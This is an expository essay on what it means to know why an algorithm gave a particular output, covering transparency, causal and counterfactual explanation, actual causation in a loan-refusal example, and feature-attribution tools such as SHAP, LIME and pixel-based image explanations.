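# Knowing why an algorithm gave a particular output, and how detailed the explanation should be

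## What it means to know why an algorithm gave an output

Employers, hospitals and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to hire, what illness a patient has and who gets bail. Many of the newer algorithms are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple computing units, called nodes, that pass numbers to one another, and its behaviour depends on the strength of the connections between them. A training process adjusts these strengths, called weights, over many examples, so no programmer chooses them one by one. The people who run such a network can usually measure how often it is right, but they often cannot tell why it gave a particular output for a particular input. This is called opacity, or the black box problem. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have written about it, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

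An algorithm's output is sometimes hard to explain because of a lack of access, as the phrase "black box" suggests. A company may keep its system secret, for example. But the difficulty can remain even with full access. Suppose an employer has every weight in the network that screens its job applications, and also the number that each node passed on when the network rejected an applicant yesterday. The applicant asks why the network rejected her. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines an answer that such records would support: the application activated node 64879508, which activated another numbered node and inhibited a third, and that pattern of activation produces a negative outcome. Every part of this answer may be true, and it names real causes, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know what those nodes do in the system.

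### Transparency to a person

The applicant lacks what Vaassen calls transparency. An AI system is transparent to someone to the extent that this person is "in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes", and opaque to the extent that they are not.

The definition makes transparency a relation between a system and a person, so the same network can be transparent to the engineer who built it and opaque to the applicant. Opacity can arise because a firm does not tell people how its system works or that it uses one, because the people it tells lack the training to understand, or because not even experts can follow the system in full detail. Greif gives further reasons for keeping the person in the definition in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. People differ in what they already know about a system and what they want from it, so they differ over which of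 its elements matter. They also share limits on how much information they can take in and how complex it can be.

Transparency comes in degrees. Someone may understand only some of a system's outputs, or know only some of the causes of one output. Listing more causes does not always increase transparency, because a very long list can confuse the reader. At the other extreme, Vaassen gives the explanation that the applicant got a rejection letter because she applied, which names a cause but gives her no information she could use.

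To grasp an explanation, in this sense, is to know what caused the output and understand how the output varies with those causes. This is a modest requirement, since a person can understand that turning a knob further makes the music louder without knowing anything about the circuitry. The phrase "in a position to" widens the definition slightly further, to cover explanations of things that have not happened yet. Someone who plans to apply next year can ask which facts about her would count, and if she has no way to find out, the system is opaque to her even before it produces any output about her.

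Vaassen bases the remaining term, "causal explanation", on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes together with a change in the second or in its probability. If better references with an otherwise identical application would have got the applicant the job, or made it likelier, then her references explain the refusal. This is true however the system stores the importance of references, even if its code never mentions them, as is very probably the case in a trained network.

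### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that sets its value from the values of other variables. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of things and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does.

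Let A1 and A2 stand for two shapes, and A3 and A4 for the expressions on two faces, each with the value 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. If all four inputs are 0, the shapes match and the expressions match, so B1 and B2 are both 1, and C is 1.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Suppose an experimenter fixes B2 at 0. This overrides B2's mechanism, so B2 no longer depends on the faces, which stay as they were. B1 is still 1, so B1 and B2 now differ and C falls to 0. The experimenter learns from this that B2 makes a difference to C. Only watching the circuit would have shown just that the two tend to vary together.

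A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. "If the second face had had the other expression, the output would have been 0" is a counterfactual about the run just described. It is true in the model because setting A4 to 1 changes both B2 and C to 0. Geiger and colleagues describe explanation as identifying what makes a difference to an outcome and answering counterfactual questions.

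Changing any single input reverses the circuit's output, whatever the values of the other three, so all four inputs make a difference on every run. Saying that the shapes matched and the faces did not, which describes the circuit by its middle variables, is far more informative about why the output was "no". Which variables an explanation should use is a separate question from whether its causal claims are true.

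### Code, general descriptions and justifications

Knowing why a system gave an output is easy to confuse with several things that often accompany it.

Disclosing a system's code is not enough to make it transparent in Vaassen's sense, which depends on what the person on the receiving end understands. The employer in the example above had everything that disclosure could provide, but the system was still not transparent to them. An outsider without access to the code can also gain some knowledge of why a system decides as it does, by varying the inputs and working out which changes in input go with which changes in output. Vaassen concedes that this method has risks, because it omits the process in between and, at worst, the investigator mistakes a correlation for a cause.

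A general description of a system also differs from an explanation of one of its outputs. A firm may tell all applicants that its software weighs qualifications, experience and references, but a rejected applicant who has read this still does not know which of them decided her own case. Vaassen makes the same distinction between being told the "logic" of an algorithm and having one decision explained. An explanation of one decision also does not amount to an understanding of the system. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, gives the example of an input that immediately triggers an error message. Anybody can follow that path through the program and still know next to nothing about the rest. Creel writes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that it is reasonable to treat the transparency of single predictions separately from that of the whole model, but that one cannot replace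 the other.

Knowing that an output is justified is also different from knowing why the algorithm gave it. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that selects candidates for government jobs from a questionnaire, and stipulates that it picks better candidates than any team of humans or rival program, that people trust it, that the government answers for its mistakes, and that applicants can have another system reconsider their case. Nobody knows how it weighs the answers, though. A rejected applicant has good grounds to accept that the decision was correct, but doesn't know what produced it and so doesn't know what to do differently. Vaassen therefore regards such a system as a threat to personal autonomy. Conversely, a candidate's foreign-sounding name may explain why a hiring committee with an unconscious bias rejected them, but it doesn't justify the rejection.

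Greif distinguishes between having no insight into how a model operates and having no insight into what it represents, that is, how its workings relate to anything in the world. The two often go together but need not, and information about the inner workings may not be enough to make a model intelligible. A list of node numbers, for example, records how activity spread through the network but not what that activity had to do with references or experience.

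### Algorithm, code and run

Philosophers were writing about opacity before neural networks became common, mostly in relation to scientific simulations. The most cited definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

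This definition sets a high bar, since missing one relevant element is enough for opacity, although Humphreys remarks that readers can construct a notion of partial opacity for themselves. Whether a process is opaque also depends almost entirely on which elements count as relevant, and the definition does not settle this. In Humphreys's example, one reader considers a step in a mathematical proof an essential part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to state. If every multiplication inside a network is relevant, no human being will ever find the network transparent, but an ordinary person might know all the relevant elements if they are only the few facts about an applicant that could have changed the decision.

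In an earlier book, *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys proposed making a process transparent by breaking it into steps and imagining it slowed down until a person could examine each one. Creel objects that the obstacle is a program's size rather than its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. A large program, however, could take longer than a lifetime to check by hand. Even someone with unlimited time might follow every step and still not see how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributed.

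Her own account divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways and many languages, so a person can know the algorithm without knowing the parts of the program or how they fit together. For example, astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map distant galaxies, knew what they wanted to compute and ran the same calculation through two standard software packages. Disagreements between the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.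 A person can also know the code without knowing the algorithm. As climate models grow over many years, programmers keep them working with patches that have no basis in theory, and someone who has read each patch may still be unsure what rule the whole model now follows.

Neither kind of knowledge includes what happened on a given run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the program won't reveal that they did. Studying the program also won't reveal some problems in the data. Some courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, partly from the number of prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed too, and finding the skew requires knowing how people collected the data as well as what the program does with them.

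The division is useful for the refused applicant because her refusal might come from any of these places. The network might apply a rule that counts against her, a coding error might make the program misread her employment dates, or somebody might have entered her record wrongly. These are different answers to "why", and an investigator who looked only at the algorithm, or only at the code, would miss some of them. However, Creel restricts her account to skilled and knowledgeable people who build or use the systems, and sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise. Her account therefore doesn't cover an applicant with no training in computing, whereas Vaassen's definition applies to her directly.

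Machine learning complicates this further because it involves two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that results from it. Engineers usually know the learning algorithm completely because they wrote it, but they lack this knowledge of the learned one. Creel observes that a person with the input and weights of a small enough network could trace how each of its thousands of neurons responds to a new image, and so predict how the network will classify it. That person still wouldn't know why the network classified the image successfully or how much each neuron contributed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" systems whose inner workings are not understood. "Structurally" has a weaker sense there than in Creel's scheme, meaning that the parts can be inspected.

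### Complete access and the choice of detail

Geiger and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which scientists can record neural activity at any level of detail while an animal or a person performs a task, and can alter that activity with unlimited precision. They ask how much work would remain before the scientists could explain thought and behaviour. Many writers since the 1970s have answered that a great deal would, because productive explanations of cognition tend to lie at a higher level than single neurons. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers are often already in this position with artificial networks, where computation is the main limit on what they can observe and alter. Lack of access therefore cannot be the whole reason these networks are hard to explain.

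The difficulty also arises in physics. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. A computer that tracked every molecule in it would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and a reader would still have to find turbulence, entropy or temperature somewhere in the tape. The record determines the temperature, but a reader can work it out only if they already have the concept and know how to compute it from the motions of molecules.

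Preliminary results from a recent experiment with small networks suggest that complete access to a network is sometimes enough to know why it gave an output, and sometimes not. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute in London. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had written a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player returns a ball with a paddle. Astra set the network's weights directly, without any training. The researchers then asked Astra and another language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the weights into an ordinary computer program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also agreed about how the network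 works. Two units detect the ball's direction, four others calculate where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle to that spot. The bricks don't affect the network's moves. Given this description, anyone can say that the paddle went left at a certain moment because the ball was going to land on the left.

Goworek and colleagues also designed three new games, trained networks to play them and showed Astra the weights. Astra could tell where objects were on the board, but it mostly failed to work out the rules, such as what each move does, and often mistook the game for a well-known one with different rules. The two tests used different tasks and tools, so they are not a controlled comparison, but differences between the networks probably explain much of the gap in results. The Breakout network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights and carries out a plan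 made before the weights were chosen. Standard training sets nearly all of a network's weights without a prior plan. Astra had all the weights in both tests, but only the Breakout network was based on a short program that a reader could find.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that the search for such descriptions is a mistake. It claims that knowing a machine's parameters will never show exactly how it uses a word, that it makes no sense to look for rules in something that did not come from rules, and that the system gives a particular answer simply because people asked for it by showing the system examples. Part of this is easy to accept. An explanation need not be complete if knowing why is defined as a matter of degree. It also need not state a rule that the system follows, since a counterfactual about the applicant's references can be true of a network that contains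 no rule about references. But the network's training lies behind refusals and acceptances alike. It therefore cannot explain why the applicant was refused rather than accepted, any more than the fact that she applied can.

Even with complete access to a system, one must still choose how finely an explanation should divide up the system and its input. One could describe the refusal by the electrons in the hardware, the nodes and their activations, the mathematics of the learned function, or the facts in the application that made the difference. All of these descriptions might be true at once. People make the same choice without noticing when they explain human decisions. A report on a job search that says a candidate's references were unconvincing explains the decision by the committee's beliefs and goals rather than its members' neurons. Vaassen points out that many people doubt whether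 present AI systems have beliefs or goals, and that even a human committee's decision may depend on something else, such as an unconscious bias about names. He concludes that no fixed level is right for every case, and that one should look for the dependencies that hold up across the situations in which people will use the system.

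## Which causes explain a single output

People who ask why an algorithm gave an output usually want to know why it gave that output rather than another. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may want to know why its program refused her rather than approving the full sum, or rather than offering a smaller one. Low income might explain the first, and missed payments on earlier debts might explain the second. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI), builds such comparisons into the form of an explanation, so that one cause rather than another explains one outcome rather than another. He follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in holding that "rather than not refusing" is not a proper comparison, so someone has to name a particular alternative.

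### Choosing what to explain

How narrowly one describes an output also affects what counts as its cause. In an example from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and it burns in June instead. They conclude that the rain did not cause the fire, because it only delayed it, but did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) agrees, and Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* allows for comparisons of this kind. Similarly, a fraud check that holds up a loan application for a week explains why the bank refused it this Tuesday rather than last Tuesday, but not why the bank refused it at all.

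The output to explain from a language model could be one word, a whole answer or a long run of actions. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Once it has written "unfortunately", that word helps cause the refusal that follows. Someone explaining only the next word can take "unfortunately" as given, but someone explaining the whole answer has to account for it. If the model takes actions, such as editing files, its later inputs depend on what those actions changed, so some of the causes are outside the model.

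It is harder to identify the causes of an output that depends partly on chance. A language model gives each candidate for the next word a probability, and a separate procedure usually draws one of them at random. Suppose a model has to finish a letter with "approved" or "refused" and gives "approved" a probability of 0.3. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "approved" if the number is below 0.3. It draws 0.2, so it prints "approved". If the applicant's income had been slightly lower and had reduced the probability to 0.25, the same draw would still have given "approved". If the probability had fallen to 0.1, the draw would have given "refused". A change in income can therefore change the probability without changing the word the applicant receives. She may want to know why the model gave that probability or why she received that word, and these questions need different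 explanations.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, treats the input and any outside randomness as exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the causal model. His example is dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, but the draw among words also fits the description. Holding the draw fixed gives a definite answer about what the word would have been with a different income. If nobody recorded the draw, one can often still test claims about the probability, but not about that particular word. Some methods avoid the problem by excluding systems with random outputs, as Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*.

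Hardware can enter a causal model in the same way. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, one of the events that Creel's run transparency covers, the flip explains an output only if the output would have been different without it. An engineer can look for such effects by rerunning the program with the same input and random draw. If the output changes, something missing from the model of the program caused the change.

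Anyone explaining an output must also decide how far back to trace its causes. Karimi sorts questions about AI systems by whether they concern the data, the model or a single decision. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the data and the world they came from, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision. An explanation of one decision naturally starts with the input and takes the trained network as given. Training cannot explain why the network refused one applicant and accepted another, but it can explain why this network refuses an applicant whom a differently trained one would accept. Buijsman gives the example of a network that relies on fingers to recognise a tench, because anglers like to hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers in a photograph explain why the network labelled it "tench" rather than another fish, and the training photographs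 explain why the network relies on fingers.

The causes of an output also differ from the causes of the thing the output describes. A flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But Buijsman points out that if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the length of the shadow explains the program's answer.

### One refusal with two sufficient grounds

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone who has a low income or is in arrears, and one applicant meets both conditions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causation, which concern particular events. The standard legal test for actual causation is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

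The test fails here because the applicant's low income and her arrears were each enough for the program to refuse her. Changing only one of them would not have changed the output, so by this test neither caused the refusal, and there is no other candidate. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes the same problem using the example of a forest fire, where lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire.

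Halpern and Pearl's definition is an attempt to repair the test. It always applies relative to a causal model. Let I be 1 if the applicant's income is low, A be 1 if she has arrears, and R be 1 if the program refuses her, with each being 0 otherwise. The program's rule makes R equal to 1 whenever I or A is 1, and in this case all three are 1. A fact, or a set of facts, is a cause of the refusal if it meets three conditions:

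1. The facts and the refusal both occurred.
2. The refusal would not have occurred if the facts had been different, possibly while one holds certain other variables fixed.
3. No smaller set of these facts meets the first two conditions.

The versions of the definition differ over what one may hold fixed. In Halpern's modified version, one may hold other variables only at their actual values. If one sets only I to 0, A is still 1, whether or not one holds it there, so R is still 1 and low income by itself is not a cause. For the same reason, the arrears by themselves are not a cause. Setting both I and A to 0 makes R 0, and changing only one of them does not, so the low income and the arrears together meet all three conditions and are the cause of the refusal. Each fact is part of that cause.

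The two earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, allow other variables to take values they did not actually have, within certain restrictions. We can therefore assume that the applicant had no arrears. Under that assumption, a low income leads to refusal and a higher one to approval, so low income is a cause. By the same reasoning, the arrears are also a cause.

The disagreement is partly about wording, since Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his version. But his version distinguishes this program from a more lenient one that refuses only applicants with both a low income and arrears. Under the lenient rule, each fact passes the but-for test, so each is a cause by itself in every version of the definition. The applicant would want to know which rule the bank uses, because she could have got the loan by changing either fact under the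 lenient rule but would have had to change both under the actual one.

Halpern forbade values that variables did not have because imagined changes can make almost anything look like a cause. In one of his examples, an assassin decides against poisoning a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the person who drinks it survives. In the earlier versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. In the modified version, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, and Halpern allows that even this may strike some people as wrong. He knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

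Under these definitions, a fact either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, adds a degree of responsibility, based on the original version of the definition. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that fact. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each voter's degree is 1. If she wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the loan case, removing the arrears would make the refusal depend on income, so k is 1 and the low income's degree is 1/2. The arrears have the same degree. Under the lenient rule, each would have a degree of 1.

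These numbers can add up to more than 1, as they do for eleven voters with 1/6 each, so they are not shares of a total. They also don't measure moral responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

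### How the program reached the refusal

The model so far does not include the order in which the program checks the two facts. Suppose it checks income first and, if income is too low, refuses the application without reading the payment record. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. To include the order, the model needs two more variables, one for a refusal at the income check and one for a refusal at the arrears check. The program never reached the arrears check, so no refusal took place there. If that fact is held fixed and the applicant's income is changed to an adequate one, there is no refusal. Low income is now a cause by itself. The arrears are not even part of a cause, since removing them changes nothing, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

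This agrees with how we would naturally describe what happened, but it depends on an odd supposition, because a working program's arrears check would have refused an applicant who had an adequate income but was in arrears. Chockler and Halpern raise the same worry about the bottle. To show that Suzy's throw was the cause, one can suppose that she didn't throw and that Billy threw and missed, although his aim is perfect in the story. They mention a refined definition that allows only combinations one considers reasonable.

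"The program refused you because of your income" is therefore true of this program, even though a higher income would not have got the applicant the loan. Someone can know the actual cause of an output without knowing what would have changed it. A program that stops at the first failed check and one that always reads both facts give the same output for every possible applicant, so nobody can tell them apart by testing inputs and outputs.

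Which facts count as causes can also depend on the variables included in the model. Suppose the program always reads both facts and then records one of three grounds for refusal: income only, arrears only, or both. If one holds "income only" and "arrears only" at their actual value of 0 and supposes that the income was adequate, then "both" is also 0, and no ground for refusal remains. Low income therefore becomes a cause by itself, and so do the arrears. Halpern, who makes this argument about the forest fire, considers it a merit of his definition. Someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about as well as whether it did.

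Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, shows how to calculate responsibility for a system that can only be tested from outside. His example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, with four features that can each be 0 or 1. It gives the input 1, 0, 0, 1 the label 0. Changing the first feature alone changes the label, so that feature has responsibility 1. Changing only the second feature, or only the third and fourth together, leaves the label the same, but changing all three changes it. If no smaller set of changes alongside the second feature would change the label, the second feature has responsibility 1/3. Calculating these values exactly is intractable in general, even when every feature is 0 or 1.

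An investigator can also declare some features fixed, and Bertossi leaves this choice to the application. In the loan case, the applicant cannot undo a payment she missed three years ago. If the investigator treats her arrears as fixed, no permitted change makes the refusal depend on her income, and the responsibility of her income falls from 1/2 to 0.

### Rules and single counterfactuals

A list of causes, even with degrees attached, does not tell the applicant how the output depends on them. Woodward's account of explanation requires this as well. As Buijsman quotes it, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y consists of a generalization about how changes in another variable X go with changes in Y, and a statement that X in fact has the value x. X may stand for several variables at once. The explanation must meet three conditions:

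1. The generalization and the statements about X and Y are true, at least approximately.
2. According to the generalization, Y takes the value y if an intervention sets X to x.
3. There is some other value of X for which the generalization correctly gives a different value of Y.

The rule "The program refuses anyone with a low income or arrears" meets these conditions when combined with the facts that the applicant has a low income and has arrears, because it correctly predicts approval for someone with neither problem. Her low income and the rule "The program refuses people with low incomes and approves everyone else" do not explain her refusal, because this rule implies that she would have got the loan with a higher income, which is false as long as she has arrears.

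An intervention on X must also affect Y only through X. If the applicant raises her income by changing jobs, and the program also considers how long people have been in their jobs, a second refusal would not show that income makes no difference.

Buijsman adapts Woodward's conditions to algorithms. A generalization explains an algorithm's output for a certain input if it gives the same output for that input, within a chosen margin of error, and also gives the right output for at least one input where the algorithm's output is different. The second requirement is weak, since the generalization may be wrong for all other inputs. These conditions do not cover what makes one explanation deeper than another.

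The second half of the requirement excludes some rules that predict outputs perfectly. For a program that recognises robins, one such rule is a list of all the pictures it labels "robin". Buijsman compares this to giving a long list of robin sightings to a child who asks why a bird is a robin. "Because it has a distinctive red breast" is a better answer, since it also tells the child which birds are not robins.

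*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a form of explanation meant to help people understand decisions, contest them and get different ones in future. Each explanation states the values that led to a score, then other values that would have led to a different score with everything else unchanged. A loan applicant might be told, "If you had earned £30,000 and had no arrears, the bank would have approved your loan." Such statements don't require a general rule and are easier to compute than one.

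Buijsman thinks a single counterfactual explains only if it suggests a rule to the reader. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" helps because people know that it takes a certain speed to break glass. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" may also be true, since stronger gravity could have pulled the ball to the ground first, but it does not help anyone who does not know the physics. Counterfactuals about algorithms can have the same problem. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual is true and the change is small, but readers still cannot predict in which other pictures a yellow object will cause a mistake.

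The loan statement has a similar gap. It is true under the bank's actual rule, but it would also be true under the lenient rule, where either change alone would have been enough. Many methods therefore search for the smallest change that alters the output. Vaassen takes up an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that how small a change is depends on a person's circumstances. Getting a better-paid job may be easier than moving to another postcode for one person but not for another. Vaassen suggests offering people several realistic ways of changing the outcome to choose from, though he leaves open whether this is practical.

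Combining a rule with separate counterfactuals does not fully solve the problem either. The tool LORE might report that a lender's program refuses clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, but would approve them if their income were above 900. Buijsman notes that an applicant who earns 850 learns nothing from this, because the rule covers only refusals and no single statement covers both outcomes.

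Buijsman supports his preference for rules with several experiments on how well people understand a system after seeing explanations of it. Lim and colleagues (2009), and later Lim and Dey (2013), found that people predicted a system's behaviour most accurately when they had seen rules for why it gave one output or did not give another. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples, using a system that advised on insulin doses. For each decision, one group saw rules and another saw two counterfactual cases with the most relevant variable highlighted. Only the group that saw rules was better at identifying the factors behind the advice than people who got no explanation, and neither group was better at predicting the advice.

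This only partly supports Buijsman, since knowing a generalization should help most with prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, because each applied to a single decision. A typical rule was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who see several explanations of single outputs try to work out a general rule and usually get it wrong. The experiments give some reason to state a rule rather than leave people to guess it, but they do not show that every rule helps.

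Chen and colleagues have since proposed measuring how well a rule separates two outcomes by multiplying two proportions: how often the output occurs for inputs that fit the rule, and how often it fails to occur for inputs that do not. A rule can score highly because it describes most of a system's behaviour well, and still be the wrong explanation of one output. Suppose the rule is that low income goes with refusal, and a tenth of the applicants with adequate incomes have arrears. The bank refuses everyone who fits the rule and approves nine-tenths of the others, so the score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Yet the rule would mislead the applicant in the example, for whom a higher income makes no difference.

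### Which pixels explain a label

The loan program uses two facts, but a small photograph may contain 50,000 pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies the theory of actual causation to programs that label photographs. In its causal model, each pixel is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the program still gives the original label.

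A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a set that changes the label when only those pixels are masked. A complete explanation is a set that does both. Each must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it does the same. In the loan case, where masking a fact would mean replacing it with a favourable one, low income is sufficient for the refusal and so are the arrears. Only the two together are necessary, because the applicant must change both to get the loan. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* likewise counts each of two arsonists as an explanation of a fire that either could have started alone.

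Kelly and Chockler tested three image classifiers on three standard collections of photographs. They used their own tool, ReX, to rank pixels by approximate responsibility and then add them in that order until the classifier gave the original label again. The resulting sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average. When they ranked the pixels with LIME, an older explanation tool, the average was about 14%. With a third tool, Grad-CAM, the size varied widely by classifier, averaging about 2,600 pixels for one and 30,500 for another. Finding the smallest sufficient sets exactly is intractable, so these sizes all come from an approximate search, and smaller sets may exist.

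A few per cent of an image can be enough to produce a program's label but not its confidence in that label. One classifier labelled a picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the pixels sufficient for that label gave a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore also looked for complete explanations, which restore the original confidence. These took up 53% to 59% of the image on average, depending on the tool, and 82% for the washbasin. So an explanation can take up 4% of the image or more than half of it, depending on whether it has to account for the confidence as well as the label, and whether it has to be necessary as well as sufficient.

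In these systems, adding inputs to a sufficient set can also change the output. A small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", and so was the whole picture, but adding at most 20 more pixels to the small set changed the label to a kind of newt. Such a set is guaranteed to produce the label only when all the other pixels are masked, not when only some of them are.

The label a classifier gives after the necessary pixels are masked can also be informative. Masking the complete explanation of a picture labelled "colobus monkey" changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The masked pixels around the muzzle therefore explain why the label was "colobus" rather than "guenon", but not why it was a monkey at all.

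### Scores for features

LIME and SHAP, the most widely used explanation tools, give each feature of an input a positive or negative score that is supposed to show how far it pushed the output up or down. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two have more than 100,000 citations between them. Both tools alter the input many times and record how the output changes. By default, each explanation takes about 500 extra runs of the system with SHAP and 5,000 with LIME.

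The scores do contain causal information, since altering an input and observing the output is a kind of intervention, but they leave out much of what an explanation needs. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the loan case, the calculation starts with an approved applicant who has an adequate income and no arrears, then adds the two unfavourable facts one at a time. Under the bank's actual rule, the first fact added changes the decision and the second has no effect, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each fact a score of 1/2. Under the lenient rule, only the second fact added changes the decision, so each fact again scores 1/2. The scores are identical even though the applicant would have to change both facts to be approved under the actual rule and only one under the lenient rule. The degree of responsibility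 distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1/2 under the actual rule and 1 under the lenient rule.

SHAP usually compares an input with an average over many others rather than with one chosen applicant, and the numbers would then differ between the two rules. Buijsman objects to this too, because the average output becomes the unstated alternative, and the person asking may have a different one in mind. He also objects more broadly that scores show which features matter but not how. He makes the same point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its label. Such tools are still useful for finding faults. For example, if they show that a program for detecting tanks depends on the sky, people can tell that something is wrong without a full explanation.

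Rawal and colleagues add that methods of this kind assume that an investigator can run the system on new inputs, that the system responds to artificial inputs as it does to real ones, and that its output usually changes when a few features do. The last assumption often fails for systems that answer only yes or no. It also fails for the applicant with two sufficient grounds for refusal if the investigator changes only one fact at a time.

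Their own method estimates how much knowing a feature's value should change one's prediction of the system's output, without altering the input. In one comparison, a program gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Both methods ranked her glucose level as the most important feature, but her age raised the probability according to SHAP and lowered it according to the new method. These results need not conflict, because knowing a patient's age also gives information about her other features, whereas changing her age in the input leaves those features unchanged. On an interventionist account, only the effect of changing the input is causal, so the new method's scores are better evidence of what to expect from the system than of why it gave this output.

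Rawal and colleagues also used a program that predicts the outcome of appeals to check whether the scores highlight the passages of court judgments that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their method reached 0.77, SHAP 0.74, LIME 0.62 and random scores 0.47. This is reassuring for someone who wants the program to rely on the same passages as a lawyer, but it is weak evidence about causes. The program may rely on passages that no lawyer would mark, and an accurate explanation of its output would then disagree with the annotators.

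### What an explanation from outside leaves out

Most of these methods explain an output after the fact, using the system's inputs and outputs. In a 2019 paper, Rudin objected that such explanations omit details of the process that led to the output, and these may be the ones that mattered. Vaassen agrees that this is a risk but denies that it is unique to algorithms. Any explanation of an event leaves out an enormous number of things that contributed to it, and may leave out the wrong ones. He concludes that rejecting these methods merely because they could be mistaken would hold algorithms to a far higher standard than other things people explain. A method should be judged by whether it reliably gives the right explanations where people use it, which has to be investigated case by case.

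Vaassen's reply shows that leaving things out does not by itself make an explanation false. It does not show that any particular method leaves out the right things, and he does not claim that it does. How much Rudin's objection matters also depends on what the person wants to know. In the earlier example, no test of inputs and outputs can reveal that the program stopped at the income check and never read the payment record. This does not matter to an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan, because she needs a higher income and a clean record either way. But if the arrears on her record are a clerical error, she may want to know whether the error played any part in the refusal. It played a part if the program read both facts and recorded both as grounds, but not if the program stopped at the income check. To find out which happened, she would need evidence from inside the program,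 such as its code or a log of the run.

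## Tests for the right amount of detail

A lender that refuses an applicant because of her income might tell her that she earns exactly £22,000, that she earns less than £30,000, or only that she did not meet its requirements. All of these could be true, but they suggest very different things about what would have got her the loan. Philosophers have proposed several tests for choosing between such descriptions, and they usually try them out on an example involving a pigeon.

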